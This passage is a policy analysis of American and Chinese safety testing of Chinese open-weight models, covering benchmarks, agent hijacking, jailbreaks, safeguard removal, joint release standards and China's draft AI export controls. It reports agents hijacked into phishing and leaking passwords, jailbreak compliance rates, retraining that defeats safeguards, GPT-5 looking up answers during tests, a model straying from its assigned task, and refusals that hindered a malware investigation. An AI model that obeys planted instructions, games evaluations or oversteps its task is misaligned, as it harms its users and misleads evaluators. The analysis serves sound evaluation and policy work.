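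A Chinese model can look stronger or weaker depending on which American model it is compared with. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. But in the same comparison, Kimi scored higher than gpt-oss, an American model that is also open-weight, on seven of the eight benchmarks.

CAISI estimates how many months a model is behind using a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results, then finds the date when American models had the same ability.

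CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability at 800 points and GPT-5.5's at 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

A single ability score hides large differences between subjects. V4 Pro almost matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but solved an estimated 32% of one set of hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI gave its five subjects equal weight, and a different weighting would have produced a different lag. Epoch AI used different benchmarks to estimate a four-month lag for open-weight models.

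DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro put it about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI rated it lower, and thinks this is partly because it used benchmarks that DeepSeek did not report, including some that are not public. CAISI chose all the benchmarks before it saw any results, which helps prevent it from picking tests on which a Chinese model does badly. But outsiders cannot repeat the private tests. For example, DeepSeek could not check why V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

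Kimi K3 was the most capable at hacking of the Chinese models tested in the five reports. It scored 32% on ExploitBench's exploit-writing tasks, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Those models achieved the most serious type of attack in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

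Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable public models did so in six and seven. That one success may matter more to defenders than Kimi K3's average result. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone gave it initial access.

### Agent hijacking

An attacker can hide instructions in the emails, websites and other outside material that an AI agent reads. CAISI defines agent hijacking as the use of such instructions to make an agent do something harmful, such as stealing its user's data. Hijacking mainly endangers the people who use the model, whereas weak safeguards also endanger everyone else.

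In the 2025 tests, agents that used R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents that used American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked passwords. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts, while the leading American model sent none.

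GLM-5.2 was much harder to hijack. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, selected the most effective one for each model and situation, and never hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. Chinese models are therefore not all as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's were in 2025.

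### Requests a model should refuse

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. When CAISI used a common jailbreak in 2025, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten longer tasks where it had to develop working attacks step by step. CAISI thinks this is because the 30 requests stated a malicious purpose and the longer tasks did not. A criminal can leave the purpose out, so the longer tasks are probably the better guide to misuse.

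GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answer was right, so the danger is hard to judge. On a new chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, models were right about half the time, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The government had recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

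A higher refusal rate does not always make a model safer. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead (Hall 2026, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*). A test that counts every refusal as a success would count these too, even though they hindered the investigation.

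### Filters on and filters off

CAISI measured the capability of the American models Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards, which are filters that work separately from the model. It tested resistance to hijacking and misuse on the public versions, with the filters on. GLM-5.2 had no added filters in either kind of test. CAISI did not remove any model's refusal training.

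Each choice is reasonable, because filters could stop a test before the model had shown what it could do, and people who download GLM-5.2 get a bare copy. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, but an ordinary user who gave GPT-5.5 the same tasks would have to get past its filters. GLM-5.2 may therefore be more useful to some attackers than one would expect from the scores alone.

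All the American models in the safeguard tests were closed, so the results combine the effect of a Chinese developer's training with the effect of publishing the weights. CAISI could have separated these effects by including an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss, as it did in its 2025 capability tests. It could also have added the same filter to every model.

CAISI did not use Z.ai's own service, so the results also do not show how safe that service is. CAISI warns that tests there might have given different results, especially on safeguards. Because users can remove a downloaded model's training to refuse, CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

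CAISI and AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before the deadline Moonshot AI had set for releasing the weights. They ran only some tests because of how the model was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so the estimate is less certain than those for other models.

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the model in two setups. The first used Moonshot AI's service, with its filter active and the model reasoning before it answered. The second used the official weights on another company's servers, with no filter and with reasoning turned off. Testing both setups is closer to what a tester needs, but they differ in three ways. If the second gave more harmful answers, the cause could be the missing filter, the missing reasoning or the different host. Finding out which would require changing them one at a time.

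### Other evaluators' results

Tests by other groups do not always show American models ahead. In November 2026 the Israeli security company A Security built web applications with 14 planted flaws each and had seven models look for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did best, finding 93% of the flaws in every run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once over three runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the five closed models, also found 86% per run.

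A Security's results do not contradict CAISI's. A Security tested different models on a different task, finding flaws in web applications, and included none of Anthropic's models. The company created the applications for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. But it ran the models through different providers with different configurations, and its own system did some of the work of finding flaws, so other setups could change the costs and perhaps the ranking. DeepSeek also strayed from its assigned task more often than the other models. This would matter little to an attacker, but it could lead a security team to test systems without permission.

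In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On ExploitBench it came third behind those two. Z.ai had published no results on hacking ability, agent security or safeguards for GLM-5.2, so outsiders had to rely on CAISI and a few other testers. They had the company's figures for GLM-5.3, but no weights to check them with until the staged release was complete.

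### Chinese tests

The main Chinese counterpart to CAISI's work comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank under the industry ministry. It tested 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai for malfunctions, such as faulty code and invented facts, and for misuse, such as requests for malware. CAICT rated two of the models high-risk, according to the newsletter ChinAI (2026). AI Safety in China reported that CAICT also warned that coding models could enable large cyberattacks without human operators.

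CAISI has a similar concern, but it compares a Chinese model with American ones and estimates when American models reached the same ability. CAICT graded Chinese models by risk level, so its "high risk" rating does not show whether GPT-5.5 would have received the same rating.

CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group also examined the reasoning that DeepSeek R1 writes before it answers. About 6% of these reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. A test of final answers alone could miss such material, because a model may leave it out of its reply.

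CAICT has also run a safety benchmark with new results each quarter. At the end of 2024 it covered seven language models and nine that also handle images or other media. ChinAI (2025) noted that CAICT does not publicly match the scores to companies and that the updates had become narrower. A company can learn privately that its model did badly, but customers and foreign researchers cannot tell which models did. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. Companies that expect poor results can choose not to register, whereas CAISI chooses which models to test and names them.

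Developers' own publications fill few of these gaps. DeepSeek describes in a public document its safety evaluations, simulated attacks, and use of automatic filters and human review for problems in its data. The news site Arab48, reporting on SemiAnalysis's survey of Chinese releases, points out that such a description differs from a test result for a specific model. Of the 31 releases in the survey with published safety results, only nine had them by the time of release.

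### Political content

CAISI's tests also measure whether models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In the 2025 report, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models. The test had 190 questions, according to iHLS, an Israeli security news site.

In CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's agreement with the party's talking points depended heavily on the language of the question. In Chinese, it agreed with about 26% of them, roughly the same as R1-0528. In English it agreed with 7%, and in Spanish and Arabic with very few. An evaluator who tested only in English would have missed most of the censorship. CAISI had expanded its question set since the DeepSeek report, so the scores in the two reports are not comparable.

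CAICT has observed that Chinese safety tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent. An answer that CAISI counts as censorship could therefore pass a Chinese test, and one that CAISI prefers could fail it. CAISI's test can show users which political positions a model favours, but it covers only one government's narratives.

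### Safety findings and national advantage

American officials presented the DeepSeek report as a victory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to the report itself. NIST's summary also put performance, cost and popularity alongside hijacking and safeguards. This makes it easy to mistake a commercial comparison for a security finding, even though a cheaper or more popular model is not necessarily safer.

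CAISI's measurements can be accurate despite their political presentation. CAISI has published results that favour Chinese developers, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and the finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor on price. These results are good evidence that CAISI does not simply publish whatever helps American companies.

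Congress has mixed the two subjects further. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report whose findings cover security risks as well as America's lack of a competitive open-weight alternative and China's strategy for making other countries dependent on its models. The committee chairmen compare the spread of these models to that of Huawei's telecommunications equipment. They also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. This is possible, since no set of tests covers every situation, but the same is true of American models. By this argument, no test result could rule out such behavior in a Chinese developer's model.

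Some Chinese commentators dismiss such assessments as a pretext. In 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. Editors at the Chinese magazine Wenhua Zongheng replied in an introduction to their translation of the proposal that the supposed threats ultimately served to lobby the American government to suppress China. They did not dispute individual test results and were not replying to CAISI, but readers who share their view may distrust CAISI's hijacking figures because of the statements that accompany them. In The Wire China, Loke and Casper warn that both countries may be tempted to use safety standards as weapons.

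### Unequal access

American testers can keep copies of most leading Chinese models, retrain them, and repeat experiments years later. Chinese testers cannot do this with the strongest American models, which they can reach only through the developer's service. The developer can change the model, block an account, or filter out the prompts a tester most wants to try.

CAISI could also test American models with their filters disabled, which ordinary customers cannot do. A Chinese institute could repeat the tests of GLM-5.2 on its own computers, but would need help from Anthropic and OpenAI to repeat the tests of the American models in the comparison. It would also have trouble studying a closed model's reasoning as CAICT studied R1's, because American developers increasingly obscure their models' reasoning, in part to stop rivals from training on it (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing’s AI ambitions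 are under threat as models may fall behind*).

Researchers' access to models can depend on what they study as well as on their nationality. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies offer special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. A Chinese academic who wanted to test an American model's hacking ability would probably face both obstacles. As a result, public evidence about Chinese models' weaknesses may grow faster than evidence about American ones, even if American models are no safer.

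### A common test

Chinese and American testers would first have to agree on exactly which version of a model to test, which is not simple even for open weights. For example, CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to use that version in its own service. With a closed model, the developer would have to keep one version available and confirm that it had not changed.

They would also need the same settings, since small differences can affect the result. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench was 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report with AISI two weeks later.

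Testers could publish harmless questions after use, so that others could repeat the test, and keep a fresh set for the next round. Questions about weapons would have to stay secret. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is one possible template for a shared procedure. It sends every system a set of prompts, uses other AI models to judge which responses break a common standard, and grades each system on a five-point scale. Chinese and American reviewers would still need to check those judgements in both languages.

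Even hacking exercises with definite answers need such checks. When CAISI read the records of its Cybench tests, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. It found no such cases for the DeepSeek models. Without this check, the American models would have received credit for exercises they had not solved themselves.

A common test could start with gpt-oss and GLM-5.2, since both sides can download them. Each side would run both models, exchange full records of the runs, and score the other side's runs without seeing the scores that side gave them. If the scores differed, both sides could use the same records to find out why.

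## A proposal for common rules on releasing open-weight models

Even if Chinese and American testers gave a model the same scores, they might disagree about whether its developer should publish the weights. In June 2026 Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on safeguards, proposed in The Wire China that the two countries work out common standards for such decisions. They would start with a working group, which would not require a treaty. Technical and policy experts would meet regularly to compare concerns and practices, with input from each country's leading developers. If that went well, the group could help write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models, and later discuss red lines for closed ones.

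Loke and Casper's argument has three premises. Open-weight models cross borders easily, so one country's rules cannot contain the risk. Anyone can check whether a published model meets a standard, so the two sides do not need to trust each other much. And both governments want open models to thrive, but a disaster could prevent that by turning the public against the models. Loke and Casper conclude that the governments have a reason to agree on standards and a way to check compliance. Each premise is partly true but has a gap that limits what the group could achieve.

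### Who would suffer the harm

Open-weight models clearly spread, since people almost anywhere can download them. Loke and Casper point to research in which people with small computing budgets made open models more useful for causing biological harm and for hacking. It is less clear that the Chinese and American governments expect such misuse to harm them equally.

Graham Webster of Stanford, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), argues that a threat depends on the user as well as the model. Anthropic had a skilled security team and a great deal of computing power when it used Mythos to find long-standing software flaws, and a criminal who downloaded a model would have to supply both. A senior engineer at Z.ai, interviewed for Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), went further and said that publishing the weights changes little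 for China's security. He argued that most people cannot run the largest models at a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has the capacity to do so, already has better models.

This is not very reassuring, because the engineer's company benefits from open releases and attackers can rent hardware by the hour. But Chinese officials may reason similarly. Webster adds that China was already very vulnerable to hacking by other states, and that Chinese experts expect any extraordinary danger to appear first in the more advanced American models. A government that expects to see the danger coming has less reason to accept limits now. However, a cyber catastrophe caused with a Chinese model could damage China's reputation even if all the victims were abroad. Webster compares this to the recriminations over Covid.

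### What the weights reveal

Once a model is public, outsiders can measure what it can do and how easily they can remove its safeguards. They can sometimes also find out where it came from. The Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 with some government funding, and the model's configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

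Model weights do not come with a list of the training data or the developer's test records. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found that DeepSeek's disclosures about V3 did not make clear which data the company had collected itself and which came from existing public datasets. DeepSeek also wrote that some web pages in its data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately included such material in the final phase of pre-training. Nobody can confirm that claim about intent by examining the weights.

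A bigger problem is that outsiders can inspect an open-weight model only after its release, when the developer can no longer recall it. A rule requiring developers to test a model before release applies while the model is still as secret as any closed one. So the advantage that Loke and Casper see in open-weight models is smallest for the rules most likely to prevent harm. It still has some value as a deterrent, since a developer that expects rivals to repeat its tests has a reason to report them honestly.

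Regulators may also have little warning that a release will be dangerous. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributed its gains to post-training, the stage that follows initial training on large amounts of text (TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026)). According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that it had only scaled up this stage. A standard that required new tests only for a new base model would not have required them for GLM-5.3. Other developers can also train a published model further, so a more dangerous version may soon follow the one that passed the test.

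### Openness and market share

On 23 July 2026 the United States and China joined 19 other Asia-Pacific economies in a public statement that supported open-source AI with "strong security assurance" (The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC*). A working group could start from that phrase, although the two governments could have quite different tests in mind.

Each government mainly wants its own country's open models to succeed. Cheung and Wang quote Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, who argues that countries which adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and norms that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the US government should make safer American open models a national priority to avoid ceding the field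 to China. The White House was also drafting plans to demand that other countries stay out of Beijing's AI framework, according to a Reuters report cited in Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026).

In these circumstances, a safety standard also affects trade. A low limit on models' hacking ability would mostly constrain Chinese companies, because they publish most of the strongest open models. A rule that treated any model without government approval as unsafe could shut American models out of countries that follow Chinese standards. The group could more easily agree on rules that every developer can meet with modest effort, such as publishing test results in a common format.

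Companies may be more willing than governments to accept common rules. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said his company has to publish its weights to enter the American market because customers there do not accept its online service. A company that publishes weights to earn trust also has some reason to welcome a credible test.

### Measures the group could start from

Loke and Casper do not say what the standards should contain. Developers and researchers have already tried several measures, with mixed results.

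Testing before release is the most familiar measure. The testers give a model dangerous tasks and compare its scores with a threshold set in advance. The result depends heavily on the harness, the software that lets a model use tools, run code and work as an agent. Foerster, the Cambridge researcher, told Hall that much of the danger lies in this surrounding software. A developer that tests with a basic harness may therefore underestimate what the model will do for users once somebody builds a better harness. The developer could respond by changing the service if the model were closed, but not if it were open.

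Harmful fine-tuning addresses another weakness of ordinary tests, that a model may refuse tasks it is able to do. The developer trains a copy of its model to be as dangerous as possible and tests that copy. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It trained the larger version on hacking exercises and on biology problems, with web browsing for the biology problems. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level in both areas. It was only slightly better at biology than other open models.

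This is good evidence about the attacks OpenAI tried. An outsider with better data or a newer method might elicit more dangerous capabilities from the same weights, so the result is a minimum estimate of the danger. The comparison with other models also changes as those models improve. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises release decisions that rest on a developer's own framework and a changing baseline, without outside oversight. In its example, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

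Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In 2025 Casper and researchers from AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI removed text related to biological threats from a dataset and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. But they were far smaller than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, and filtering does not stop a user from putting the missing information in a prompt. Filtering is probably much less suitable for preventing hacking, because programmers need to understand the flaws that hackers exploit in order to fix them.

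Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to survive retraining. In one approach, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model to be harmful, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well, and repeats this many times. The inventors of one such method reported in 2024 that it withstood hundreds of steps of harmful training. A Princeton-led team soon showed that small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the training examples, could defeat this kind of defence, and concluded that it is very easy to overestimate how durable a safeguard is. A standard could require developers to report how much retraining their safeguards withstood, but requiring safeguards that nobody can remove would be premature.

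In a staged release, a developer gives some users access before it publishes the weights, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. Permanent controls are stricter. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Z.ai's restrictions ended once it published the weights. Two weeks is enough to fix some flaws, but hospitals and small companies often take much longer to install updates.

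Documentation takes the least work of the proposed rules and lets outsiders compare how developers follow the others. A model card, the document that accompanies a release, can state where the training data came from, which tests the developer ran and with what settings. But Fudan University, drawing on the 2026 AI Index, reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 as major developers disclosed less about their training data and the size of their models.

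### Who publishes safety results

Concordia AI found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results in the previous year, but this count is generous because a company needed results for only one release to be included. SemiAnalysis found results for only 3.6% of Chinese releases, but its method was strict. It required a specific result for a named model and did not apply a flagship model's results to the smaller versions released alongside it, as Arab48 explains. A company that publishes many sizes of each model will therefore have a low rate even if it tests the largest one carefully. SemiAnalysis warned against using the rates to rank companies by safety.

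Neither group did the same count for American open-weight releases, so there is no comparable figure. OpenAI published its results for gpt-oss, including those for the harmful copies. Meta reported that Llama 3 gave volunteers no significant help with simulated cyberattacks. Both releases had more published testing for severe risks than SemiAnalysis found for any frontier text model from a major Chinese developer, but two examples do not show what American developers usually do.

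Company-wide grades do not divide neatly by country either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (European). It ranked Anthropic highest, but Anthropic's strongest models are closed, so its grade is weak evidence of how American companies handle open releases.

Chinese developers also have less control over what they disclose. Z.ai set up a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it and said it would publish future findings through state databases (Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*). Chinese rules govern how companies disclose such flaws, and require them to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. A common documentation standard would have to specify which flaws and incidents a developer must disclose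 abroad.

### American policy

President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 treats open models as central to American innovation. His executive order of 2 June 2026 addresses the risks of frontier models. It sets up a voluntary programme in which companies submit high-risk models for government evaluation before release, and directs agencies to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The programme does not cover open-weight models, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. White House officials reportedly told American companies this at a private meeting on 4 August. The exemption would leave American negotiators with no domestic rule on open releases to offer as an example, though it does not stop CAISI from testing Chinese models after release. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August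 that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours.

The US government also has little legal power over published weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government rescinded it before it took effect. Some officials have since considered restricting open models. In July, 32 companies and industry groups, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, opposed a ban in a joint statement but acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" (Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026)). They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

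The government can more easily control its own purchases. In October 2026 it ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and services from their systems, citing risks to data and supply chains (Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*).

### Chinese policy

In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as full support for open-weight releases. Webster disagrees, because Xi next spoke about risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness also dates to a 2017 plan, before modern language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

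He does not expect officials to restrict open models out of fear that dissidents will use them, because the state already monitors the platforms on which dissidents would have to organise. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model can help create a pathogen seems more likely to change their minds. Even then, they might require filtered training data or stronger refusals instead of banning releases.

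Chinese scholars have proposed more specific rules. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers. Developers would only have to file basic models with regulators. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, which the government has since begun to draft. Developers would generally not publish technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems (Cheung and Wang). Taken literally, the restriction on finding flaws would rule out almost every good coding model.

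None of these proposals is law. According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly concern applications and their effects on users, and do not require frontier developers to assess or publish the risks posed by a model's capabilities (The Indian Express). A working group would therefore have to persuade both governments to adopt release rules that neither yet imposes on its own companies, rather than reconcile two existing systems.

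The technical work may have a Chinese partner. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a Chinese standards group whose vice-chairs come from state security and research bodies. At the group's first meeting, he suggested exploring mutual recognition of evaluation results, in which each country would accept the other's tests (AI Safety in China).

### A checklist for a model that can hack

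Suppose a company in either country wants to publish a large coding model that is about as good at hacking as the best closed models of six months earlier. A checklist based on these measures might look like this:

| Requirement | What outsiders can check before release | What they can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests, with settings and full records | Nothing, unless the company gives them access | Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the tests |
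| Tests of a copy retrained for hacking | Nothing, unless the company gives them access | They can retrain their own copy, but not see how hard the company tried |
| Filtering of dangerous biological data | Nothing without access to the data | They can look for gaps in the model's knowledge, but not see what the company removed |
| Safeguards that resist retraining | Nothing, unless the company gives them access | They can try to remove the safeguards and report the cost |
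| Early access for defenders | Partners can confirm that they have it | The dates are public, but the partners' findings may not be |
| Private reports of software flaws | The software's owners can confirm that they received them | Owners can publish the flaws once they have fixed them |
| A model card | They can read it, but confirm little of it | They can test its claims about performance, but not most claims about training |

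Most of the checks before release require access to the unpublished model. A company is unlikely to give that access to a rival government's testers, but it might give it to an institute in its own country. CAISI could test American models, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could test Chinese ones. The institute would publish its scores with a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. After release, the other country's institute could confirm that the public weights have the same hash and repeat the tests.

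This would show that the institute's report was about the right model and that its scores were roughly correct, but not that the company filtered its data as it claimed or that the institute would have objected to a bad result. If the second institute got much higher scores, nobody could withdraw the model. The two sides could only investigate the difference and require more thorough tests before the next release.

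Reports of software flaws could cause the most trouble between the two governments. If a Chinese model finds a flaw in American software, the software's owner will want to know before anyone else does and before it goes into a Chinese state database. American companies would have to promise to tell Chinese owners first too. The group could agree on a deadline for telling the owner. The owner could confirm whether the developer had met it, but not whether anyone else had learned of the flaw first.

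## China's draft export controls on AI models

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed rules for exporting AI models. Their Announcement No. 48 would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The additions are 23 technologies in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to publish the weights of a very large model, although the ministries promise to grant such licences automatically. Companies had to register exports of all 40 technologies from the day of the announcement.

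In July the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry was consulting AI and chip companies about tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) named Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) among the companies consulted. Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026) described the idea as tiered controls on frontier models, covering both weights and core training data. In October the ministry confirmed that it had heard from major companies before publishing the draft.

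### Prohibited and restricted technologies

Technologies that China lists as prohibited cannot be exported, and those it lists as restricted need an export licence. For all other technologies, the exporter only has to register the contract, the commerce ministry explained in 2025. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts 23 items on AI, of which six are prohibited and 17 restricted.

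The prohibited items include AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, if it reaches set performance levels and could attack sensitive systems. They also include large models trained on China's "core data" (a more sensitive category than "important data") and high-performance agents meant mainly for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure.

The restricted items include the core technology of very large models, some kinds of AI agent, and AI that helps find software flaws. They also include the design of advanced chips and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors. Some restricted technologies are useful for defence. For example, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists systems that detect AI-generated media with at least 98% accuracy and recall (the share of fakes they catch). A Chinese team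 that built such a detector might therefore need permission to share it with American colleagues.

### Three thresholds and a separate data condition

A large model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten in certain public evaluations at the time of export.

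Core technology includes the finished weights, key checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, the architecture design, and methods for making training and use more efficient.

The first test would not restrict any current Chinese model. ChinaTalk (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. That threshold originated in the United States, where President Biden used it in his 2023 order on AI and California later adopted it in its law on frontier models.

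The second test matters more because many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts", a design in which only a small part of the model processes each token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters active at a time and D is the number of training tokens. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which, going by its name, about 95 billion are active at a time. It would need roughly 175 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would need only about seven trillion.

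Only four Chinese models had exceeded two trillion parameters by 20 October: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. ChinaTalk expects other developers to follow with their next releases, but notes that a developer could keep its models just below the threshold. Alibaba, however, plans models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

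The top-ten test is the vaguest because the ministries don't name a ranking. They refer to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms. These evaluations may measure overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something else. Rankings often differ, and a cheap, popular model could qualify through heavy use alone. Read literally, the test could also restrict a model with modest abilities because it came eighth in a safety ranking.

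Press accounts differ on whether a model must also have been trained on important data. According to The Straits Times, the proposal covers models that were trained on important data and also have two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes two separate groups: models trained on such data and models that meet the thresholds.

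The lawyers' readings of the draft support Shivam. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat important data as a separate ground for control, with exceptions that do not exempt a model from the other grounds. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) and Akin also list important data as a separate ground. So a model with 2.4 trillion parameters would be restricted even if its developer had used only public web pages, and a much smaller model could be restricted because of its data.

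The draft makes two exceptions for models trained on important data. One applies if the important data was lawfully available to the public. The other applies if the important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data, did not substantially improve research on core technology in its field, and does not reappear in the model's output. The developer must also have taken the necessary security measures. A foreign partner could hardly confirm any of this from the weights.

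### What counts as an export

An export of technology is a transfer from inside China to outside it through trade, investment or technical cooperation. A Chinese legal guide on Mondaq from 2025 says that this probably includes transfers between a Chinese company and its own foreign subsidiary. The commerce ministry explained how it would treat the main ways of offering a restricted model to foreigners:

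| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls on large models |
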